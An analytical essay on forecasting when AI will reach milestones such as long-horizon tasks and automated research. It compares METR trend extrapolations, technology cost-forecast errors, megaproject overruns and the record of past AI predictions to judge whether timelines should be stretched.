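| Doubling time | Months to reach one-year tasks | Extra months if real work needs 20 times the horizon |
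|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024, as of January 2026) | 17 | 13 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 report) | 20 | 16 |
| 131 days (since 2023, as of January 2026) | 24 | 19 |
| 196 days (since 2019, as of January 2026) | 36 | 28 |

Errors in METR's human task times probably matter less than either of these. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and rough estimates of task length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts the date by only about four months.

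Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used METR's results for 26 AI systems to compare the length of each task with how hard it was for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's January estimates, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, had one of about an hour. Some of the fast growth since 2023 therefore came from that easier range. But growth hasn't slowed since models passed that range, so this is a weak reason to expect longer doubling times.

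### How far the tests are from real work

A factor of 20 between METR's tests and real work is plausible. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October 2026, so they would probably reach 50% at around two hours, or about a twentieth of a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found larger gaps at an 80% success rate, with METR-style estimates 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google.

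Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a different index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some of the tasks that staff hand over may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse. But other tests gave similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November report included tasks that need judgment, such as designing a new test of AI for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but it chose poor measures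 of success on an open-ended research task.

The right adjustment depends on whether this gap is stable. If AI always needs a horizon 20 times longer for real work, the forecaster can add 16 months at the current pace and otherwise trust the trend. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If the horizon for real work doubles half as often as the horizon on tests, the remaining time is twice as long, and Erdil's method gives the better answer.

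OpenAI's figures for longer tasks are more encouraging. Its agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At that low success rate, the length of task they could finish more than doubled in seven months, which is about METR's long-run pace or faster. AI's ability to finish some long tasks may be improving faster than its reliability on short ones. Staff may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. A few months of data are too few to show whether the gap is widening in general.

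### How well technology trends predict

Other technologies have much longer records. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws of technological progress on cost data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from only the data available in a past year and comparing them with what happened. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, predicted best. A simple exponential trend over time, like Moore's law, did almost as well. Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast, with the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost typically rising by 2.5% a year.

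Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out in 2016 how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk that falls by a constant amount each year on average, with random variation around it. If a forecaster estimates the slope from *m* years of data and looks *t* years ahead, the variance of the error is approximately

σ² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

where σ measures the typical variation from year to year. The first term comes from surprises that have not happened yet, and the second from misjudging the slope. Their full model also lets one year's surprise carry over into the next. In hindcasts for 53 technologies, the actual errors roughly matched the predicted ones.

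Suppose costs fall by about 10% a year, σ is also about 10%, and the forecaster has five years of data. The typical error in cost is then a factor of about 1.4 after five years, 1.7 after ten and 2.7 after twenty. The cost typically reaches a given level about 3 years early or late on a five-year forecast, 5.5 years on a ten-year forecast and 10 years on a twenty-year forecast. Over long periods, these errors grow roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast, as Erdil's method would suggest. But they go in both directions, since a trend can also speed up for reasons nobody foresaw. They are therefore a reason to widen the range of dates, but not to move its middle later.

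These results may make trend forecasts look more accurate than they are. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly been falling, and people seldom collect decades of data on a technology that never developed. The costs were also for products that already existed. Solar panels produced electricity throughout the period, so nobody had to work out how a fall in cost would lead to a working panel.

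AI progress in 2026 offers one small test of leaving the trend alone. In January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March a new model had measured about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best models had reached about a working week, near the top of her range. If she had halved the slope to allow for undiscovered obstacles, she would have predicted less than ten hours. METR changed its tasks during the year, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but lowering the slope would clearly have made the forecast worse.

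### Correcting only the planned steps

The argument supports splitting a forecast into two parts. The forecaster keeps the trend forecast's central estimate but widens its range, then applies an uplift to the estimate for any steps between the measured quantity and the goal.

Suppose the trend implies that AI will be able to complete one-year tasks in tests 20 months from now. The company expects to spend another six months turning that system into an automated researcher, by connecting it to internal tools, teaching it to choose projects and checking its work. NASA programs that started at readiness level 4 had an average delay of 78%. Adding 78% to only the six months makes them about 11, for a total of 31 months. Adding 78% to the whole forecast gives 46 months, and adding nothing gives 26.

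The 20-month estimate should still have a wide range, since METR's different doubling times alone give anything from 17 to 36 months. The forecaster also has to account for the gap between tests and real work, either by requiring a longer horizon or by listing the work needed to close the gap and applying an uplift to it. Doing both would count the same obstacles twice.

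## How dated AI forecasts and plans have turned out

An uplift moves a forecast later, so it helps only if forecasters tend to expect things too soon. Planners of railways and spacecraft usually do, but AI forecasters have expected some things too soon and others too late.

Dated forecasts from the early decades of AI were mostly too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Chess took 39 years, an overrun ratio of 3.9, and the theorem took longer.

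### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year program to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. Its planners aimed for machines that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences (single steps of reasoning from a rule) per second. They also wanted the machines to translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, with people correcting the rest.

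By 1992 the project had spent about $400 million. Its engineers had linked hundreds of processors and reached roughly the low end of their target speed range. But the machines could not hold a general conversation or translate to the planned standard. In June of that year, The New York Times reported that Japan's computer makers did not want the technology.

One known obstacle was that understanding ordinary language takes a huge amount of everyday knowledge. People at the time had to write this knowledge out as rules, and faster inference did little to help. Another obstacle came from outside the project, as ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy special machines for logic programs. A list of unsolved problems in AI would probably have left this out, because it was a success in another part of the computer industry.

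Machine translation took 34 years instead of ten to reach about the planned quality, if we count Google's switch to neural networks in 2016 as the point when it did. That ratio of 3.4 is very rough, because nobody ran the test the planners had in mind. The method that worked learned from examples and owed almost nothing to logic programming, so more time would probably not have saved the original plan.

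### Promises of driverless cars

In September 2012, Google cofounder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience a self-driving car within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Google's project, which became the company Waymo, did best. In October 2020 it opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in part of the Phoenix area, eight years after Brin's remark instead of the promised five. By September 2026 its service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its overrun ratio is 1.6 if service in one suburban area fulfills the promise, or 2.8 if the promise meant something closer to 14 cities. Ford shut down its self-driving venture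 in 2022 without delivering the car, so its promise has no overrun ratio. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, in a small fleet with an employee in each car.

Driverless cars are also far less common than their makers planned. In 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced plans to build up to 20,000 of them in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. To reach a million a day, it would have to give almost 19 times as many rides outside California as inside it. Its cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other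 businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

Engineers working on self-driving cars always knew that unusual road situations would be a problem, but they didn't know how many there would be or how much each would matter. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had surely listed safety as a gap, but it probably hadn't listed this particular failure. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

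### A mathematics medal years early

More recent forecasters have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert in the field said 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. The wait was three years, about 0.2 times the 13 years the median superforecaster expected and 0.4 times the 8 years the median expert expected.

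The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI gave its model the same two sessions of four and a half hours that human contestants get, without tools or internet access. Wilkins (2025) reports in *AIs score top marks in mathematics* that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies had revealed little about how their systems worked. The missing details make the result harder to explain, but they aren't needed to judge whether it met the forecasters' standard.

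The same people also underestimated how well AI would score on three written tests. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
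| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models raised all four of these outcomes, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Both technologies depend on building plants, so the record of these forecasts looks more like that of the megaprojects.

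On the 38 tournament questions resolved so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. Combining their forecasts helped, but not enough to clearly beat that rule.

### Test scores that rose faster than expected

AI scores on two very hard tests have risen fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best AI score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects. Its creators, Phan and colleagues, reported a best score of 8% in early 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools such as web search, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

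A fast rise in benchmark scores is ahead of schedule only if someone forecast a slower one. Phan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models could plausibly pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year. The best scores by then were close to 50%, depending on whether models could use tools, so the forecast was about right. People who build a test see in detail how the latest models fail it, which may help them judge how long it will stay difficult.

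METR's time horizons allow a clearer comparison because its original estimate, from March 2025, included a growth rate. If horizons doubled every seven months, going from one hour to a 40-hour working week would take 5.3 doublings, or 37 months. AI systems reached 40 hours by November 2026, about 20 months after the estimate, or 0.54 of the projected time. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but *METR Time Horizons* also describes faster growth than the original estimate.

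Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who extended the old trend failed to anticipate a helpful discovery rather than an obstacle. An allowance that can only move a date later cannot account for such discoveries.

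### AI 2027, as graded by its authors

The AI 2027 scenario was unusually specific, so its authors could check it while most of its dates were still ahead. They express the result as a pace, where 50% means that events take twice as long as predicted, so the overrun ratio is one divided by the pace.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, an overrun ratio of 1.5. It averaged the predictions within each category first, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, or ratios of 1.3 and 1.2.

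The grades for individual predictions varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the forecast was 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

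The lowest grade, 17% of the predicted pace, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In comments on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, the authors said they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when they wrote the scenario. Growth since then was about what they expected, but from a lower starting point. Overestimating the starting point can therefore make later progress look slow.

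In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%, or an overrun ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. Some of that rise may come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which they had done badly. They also acknowledged misses that are harder to grade. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened, and AI companies had weaker security than the scenario described.

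The latest update, from November, is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). It summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which they calculate is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

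In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If better software accounts for half of AI progress, as the original model assumed, overall progress would be (1 + 1.9) / 2, or 1.45, times as fast. An overall speedup of 1.7 is therefore ahead of schedule, even though it is less than 1.9.

The new estimate is uncertain, though. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3. If 80% of that is due to AI, on a logarithmic scale, the AI speedup is between about 1.2 and 2.4, and the low end of that range is well behind the scenario. METR had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Such effects are also hard to measure in more open settings. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) judged the data from its own study of programmers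 unreliable, mainly because many refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

In response to this evidence, the authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, which had worked with them on the original forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, then to November 2027 in August. In November all the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, to arrive in 2027. A reader who stretched the authors' timelines by half after the February grade would have moved the dates later while the authors were moving them earlier. None of these milestones has arrived, so nobody can say yet who was right.

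### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025). Chief executive Sam Altman warned that the company might totally fail to meet them.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose and defined the goal, then measured and graded its own performance.

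The claim is plausible under that definition, but the definition is loose. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. That is compatible with working "under human direction", and most human interns need help too. A stricter test might have been how often the agents finish tasks that take several days, but OpenAI did not give a success rate for those.

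The second goal is still open, and its wording matters for the same reason. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a researcher that can work under human supervision. Supervision may only be a safer way to run the same system, but a supervised researcher is easier to achieve.

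### Whether tests come early and real use comes late

These cases suggest that AI reaches target test scores sooner than forecast but takes longer than forecast to become reliable in everyday use. The table compares the expected and actual waits, both measured from the date of the forecast. A ratio below 1 means the goal was reached early.

| Goal and year of forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio | Who judged |
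|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (1958) | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 | Match result |
| Machine translation (1982) | 10 years | About 34 years | About 3.4 | No agreed judge |
| Driverless rides (2012) | 5 years | 8 to 14 years | 1.6 to 2.8 | Public use |
| Olympiad gold (2022) | 8 to 13 years | 3 years | 0.2 to 0.4 | Olympiad graders, former medalists |
| Week-long tasks (2025) | 37 months | 20 months | 0.5 | METR |
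| 85% on SWE-bench Verified (2025) | Up to 5 months | More than 9 months | At least 1.8 | Automatic scoring |
| Research intern (2025) | 11 months | 10 months | About 1 | OpenAI |

The pattern has clear exceptions. Chess is as easy to score as any test, but success took four times as long as expected. A wider survey of forecasters predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Scores were already close to the test's ceiling, where a few very hard or faulty tasks can limit further gains.

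Revenue is an exception, because the forecasters in that survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Companies pay for AI only if they expect to use it, so this suggests that AI became useful in real work sooner than expected. The speedup at Anthropic is another example, if METR's estimate is right.

Whether a person checks the result may matter more than the difference between tests and use. A programmer can save time with an agent that often fails, as long as the failures are easy to spot and discard. A driverless car has to handle nearly every situation by itself. That would explain why revenue came early and driverless cars came late. But the Fifth Generation planners also expected people to correct their system's translations, and it still didn't arrive on time. With so few cases, it is easy to find a distinction that fits most of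 them.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

A check made before the forecast date can find events that came early but none that came late. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave each of ten events even odds of happening by 2032, and that five will happen by then and five later. By 2026, two might have happened, and both would look early, while the other eight couldn't yet count as late. The Olympiad forecasts have this problem if we look only at the median dates. The forecasts for the three written tests don't, because the tournament asked for scores at a fixed date, and those forecasts were also too low.

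People also pay more attention to forecasts that turned out strikingly right or wrong. Kokotajlo became well known partly because of a 2021 post forecasting the next five years, and OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the post as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what then happened. If many people publish detailed scenarios, a few will match events partly by luck, and readers will hear mostly about those. His later forecasts may still be better than average, but one earlier success is limited evidence of that. People remember Musk's promise of a million robotaxis because it was so far from what happened, but few recall any cautious engineer who said in 2016 that driverless cars would take ten years.

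Test scores are also a selected sample, because researchers tend to publish a new test when current models do badly on it and drop it once models do well. Most well-known tests therefore show a steep rise. Outdated forecasts can also exaggerate change. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, reports that expert median dates for human-level AI moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. This suggests that experts now consider the old dates too late, but it doesn't show that the new ones are right, and the figures come from groups that define the goal differently.

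### Uplifts for different kinds of goals

This record gives no good reason to add time to a forecast of when AI will reach a given score on an existing test. In recent cases, the actual wait ranged from about a fifth of the expected wait to about twice it, so a forecaster who expects a score in 24 months should keep that date and allow for anything from about 5 months to four years. The record also doesn't support adding time to forecasts of useful work that people supervise, although the evidence there is mainly revenue and one goal that OpenAI graded itself.

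A larger allowance seems reasonable for systems that must work without supervision where mistakes have serious consequences. Multiplying a 24-month plan by the driverless car ratios of 1.6 to 2.8 gives 38 to 67 months. Those ratios come from one industry whose leaders had reasons to promise early dates, so an independent forecaster probably needs a smaller allowance.

OpenAI's March 2028 goal could belong to either of the last two groups. If the company again judges its own success and the researcher works under close human supervision, the intern's record gives no reason to expect a delay. If outsiders require a system that runs its own projects without help, applying the driverless car ratios to the 29 months between announcement and deadline would put it between August 2029 and July 2032. AI 2027 now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would make even August 2029 much too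 late.

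## Where open-ended research differs from building projects

Railway planners know roughly what the finished railway should be before digging starts, but AI researchers have no comparable design to work from. They can also switch methods, borrow discoveries from other fields and use AI to do some of the work. Some of these differences make estimates based on past projects too short for AI, while others make them too long, so a forecaster can't correct for all of them by raising the uplift.

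### Goals without a fixed design

An overrun ratio divides a project's actual cost or duration by an estimate. For a railway, the estimate is usually the budget or date that sponsors approved, together with a description of the line. An AI company may announce a date, but it rarely has an approved design that defines what would count as finishing.

The goal can also move as AI improves. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a proposal to track the share of live issues that AI resolves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Cotra points out that once AI can handle some kind of issue, people will use it for every issue of that kind, and only the ones it can't solve will remain. Suppose programmers report 100 bugs a month, and AI fixes 60 of them. If programmers start using AI to fix those 60 before anyone reports them, the site will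 list only the other 40. AI's share will fall from 60% to zero, even though it can fix as many bugs as before.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the world gradually, has a similar doubt about AI that can run a successful company. Success in business means doing better than competitors, who could use the same AI.

When people keep raising the standard like this, estimates based on projects with a fixed goal are too short. They are too long if a company instead lowers the standard, as OpenAI may have done when it began describing its automated researcher as working under supervision.

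Builders change their goals too. The Sydney Opera House that opened in 1973 was a scaled-down version of the original plan. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by setting the test in advance, for example by asking each new AI system to fix the same 100 bugs. They can then check whether the date they predicted was right, though by the time AI passes the test, people may no longer think it means much, as happened with chess.

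### Missing failures

Reference classes of completed projects leave out abandoned ones. Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* cites an estimate that organizations abandon about 9% of IT projects. If 91 of every 100 projects finish, a planner who wants a four-in-five chance of finishing within budget needs a budget that would have been enough for 80 of those 91, which is the 88th percentile of completed projects instead of the 80th. For IT costs, the 80th percentile was about 1.5 times the estimate in the 2020 British update, and the 89th was 2.0 times the estimate in the 2022 study. Even a fairly low rate of abandonment could therefore raise the necessary budget from about 1.5 times the estimate to nearly twice the estimate.

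Research goals probably fail more often than IT projects. In Kahneman's example of a team writing a textbook, about 40% of similar teams never finished, and the others took seven to ten years. A new team would have an even chance of finishing by the time five sixths of the eventual finishers were done, which is near the end of that range. No amount of extra time could raise its chance to four in five, because only three in five teams ever finished.

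The completed projects in a class are probably also better managed than average, as with the few IT companies that agreed to share their data. Both problems make estimates based on them too short.

Forecasters can correct for some of this by including goals that nobody has reached yet. Suppose researchers reached three goals after 10, 20 and 30 years, and have worked on two others for 40 years without success. The average wait for the three successes is 20 years. If the chance of success is the same every year for every goal, a better estimate of the average wait is the total years of work divided by the number of successes:

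(10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 40) / 3 ≈ 47 years

People abandon projects more readily than goals. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended without producing good machine translation, but other researchers later achieved it with a different method. That counts as a failure in a forecast about the project, but as a long delay in a forecast about the technology. Most questions about AI timelines concern technologies rather than projects, so the rate at which companies cancel projects would overstate the risk that a technology never arrives.

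### Several routes to one goal

Builders have to finish every section of a tunnel, but researchers may have several ways to reach a goal and need only one of them to work.

If people must clear three obstacles in sequence to reach a goal, and each takes four years on average, the expected wait is 12 years. Suppose instead that there are three independent routes to the goal, each taking 12 years on average. If each route's chance of success stays constant over time, its waiting time follows an exponential distribution, and it succeeds at a rate of 1/12 per year. The combined rate is 3/12 per year, so the first success comes after four years on average.

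The gain comes from not knowing which route will be quick. If every route took exactly 12 years, trying three would save no time. If each were equally likely to take any length of time from 8 to 16 years, the first success would come after 10 years on average. Trying several routes also takes more people and computing power. If a company divided one team among the three exponential routes, and each went a third as fast, the average wait on each would rise to 36 years, and the first success would take 12 years on average, the same as with the whole team on one route.

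Shared obstacles reduce the gain too. Suppose all three routes depend on the same new training method, and researchers can't start the rest of any route until they have it. Each route in the table still takes 12 years on average.

| Average years on the shared obstacle | Average years left on each route | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 years |
| 4 | 8 | 6.7 years |
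| 8 | 4 | 9.3 years |
| 12 | 0 | 12 years |

In the third row, the wait is 8 + 4/3 years. Having three routes shortens only the part that they don't share.

Dead ends work the same way. If each of three routes has a 50% chance of being impossible, the chance that all three fail is one in eight if they are independent, but one in two if they all depend on the same idea.

Project-based estimates are therefore too long when AI companies pursue different approaches. But the leading companies all train large neural networks on similar chips, and many of their researchers read the same papers, so five companies are probably pursuing far fewer than five independent approaches.

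### Blockers and accelerants

Unforeseen discoveries can also speed research up. In the comments under the 2023 timelines discussion between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, one person argued that unknown unknowns should widen a forecast in both directions, because there are unknown accelerants as well as unknown blockers. The commenter considered it a huge mistake to move only the late end of the range, as many people do.

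Another commenter had worked mainly in civil engineering and on consumer products, where most surprises were blockers. In solar power and computer chips, surprises seemed balanced or even mostly helpful. The commenter asked why the fields differed. The first person replied that the difference was in how people forecast, and that the surprises in construction were just the planning fallacy.

This explanation is probably right, since a plan usually assumes that each step will work, which leaves much more room for bad surprises than good ones. But the kind of work also matters. A builder who learns of a better tunneling machine halfway through a tunnel may not be able to use it, because the contracts and the design depend on the old one. An AI researcher who reads about a better training method can often try it within days.

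Widening a forecast in both directions can change its mean. Suppose a forecaster expects a goal to take 24 months, then decides that 12, 24 and 48 months are equally likely. The median is still 24 months, but the mean rises to 28. Someone who needs an even-odds date can keep the 24-month estimate, but someone budgeting for the average wait should add four months.

### The hiding hand

In a 1967 book on development projects, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the difficulty of a project and their own ability to solve problems. He thought the two errors roughly cancel out, so people start worthwhile projects that an accurate forecast of the difficulty would have scared them away from. He called this the hiding hand.

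One of Hirschman's examples was a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85% of its bamboo supply flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo in other parts of the country, used lumber and looked into faster-growing species. The mill survived and provided thousands of jobs. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have proposed it if they had known about the bamboo.

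Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's hiding hand on 2,062 projects in 104 countries, including dams, railways and roads. If the hiding hand were typical, benefits should exceed their estimates by more than costs do. Costs averaged 1.39 times the estimate, while benefits averaged 0.9 times. Most projects had data on just one of the two, but the 327 with both had similar averages of 1.53 and 0.89. The pattern did not hold in about 80% of projects. Hirschman had studied only 11 projects, and he admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasize unexpected successes.

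In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) name the opposite case, in which optimism hides the difficulties but human ingenuity doesn't make up for them.

Other researchers defended Hirschman. *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika, 2018) objected that Flyvbjerg had tested a straw man by looking at costs and benefits too narrowly, since a badly managed project can still achieve what people wanted from it. In Ika's sample of 161 World Bank projects, the hiding hand was more common than the planning fallacy. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) found that 33% of the dams studied fitted Hirschman's version and 21% fitted the malevolent one. The first group gained $11.3 billion, and the second lost $2.3 billion.

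Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure benefits. Flyvbjerg used the traffic or electricity in a project's first year, or soon after, because later figures are rare. He argues that projects with a poor first year seldom catch up. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, for example, it had 45% of the train passengers planners had forecast for its opening year. But a project can miss both estimates and still be worth building. If planners expect a project to cost $100 million and bring benefits worth $200 million, then at Flyvbjerg's average ratios it would cost $139 million and bring benefits worth $180 million. His sample is much larger and more varied than the others, so it is better evidence about typical projects. The World Bank chose which projects to finance, and may have chosen better than most.

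This dispute matters less for forecasting dates than it might seem. Even in Hirschman's favorable cases, people had to spend money and effort on the difficulties. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, one of the exceptions in Flyvbjerg's data, had benefits 90% above the estimate but cost 45% more than planned. The hiding hand may be a good reason to start a difficult project, or to expect that people won't give up on it, but not to expect them to finish early.

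Hirschman also expected planners to learn from experience and take better risks. Flyvbjerg found no clear trend in cost overruns across 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, although overruns fell by about 0.5% a year in the smaller sample of 327. This lack of progress helps reference-class forecasting, because the overrun on a bridge from 1970 can still be a fair guide to the overrun on a new one.

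### AI that does AI research

AI research has changed much more than bridge building. Applying an uplift from past projects means assuming that people will clear obstacles about as fast as before, but AI agents now do some of that work. In mathematics, the rate at which people had solved old problems became a poor guide to future progress soon after AI began proving theorems.

OpenAI's agents raised their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, but their rate was only 25% when writing code to run models for users. Changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain some of the rise, according to EconoTimes.

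Other figures suggest that researchers rely heavily on the agents. OpenAI reports that by mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. But an agent's day isn't equivalent to a person's, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If a team of six with agents gets as much done as a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10/6). This estimate is crude because the question was hypothetical and a team's output isn't proportional to its size.

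Tasks that agents do badly limit the overall speedup. If agents do three quarters of a 12-month project ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old pace, the agents' part takes 0.9 months and the people's part takes 3. The whole project then takes 3.9 months, so it goes about three times as fast. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would still take three months.

If AI keeps improving, later obstacles take less time. Suppose research speed doubles every year, and a company meets one obstacle after another, each taking two years at today's speed. In *T* years, the company does (2ᵀ − 1)/ln 2 years of work at today's speed. Setting this equal to 2 gives about 15 months for the first obstacle. Setting it equal to 4 gives about 23 months for both, so the second takes about 8 months.

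Now suppose six months of work on each obstacle has to happen at today's pace, after the part that AI can speed up. The first obstacle then takes about 18 months and the second about 11. The company clears both in around 30 months instead of 23, and no later obstacle can take less than six months. Without speedup from AI, the two would take four years.

Computing power for experiments may be one thing AI can't speed up much. OpenAI expects it to become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

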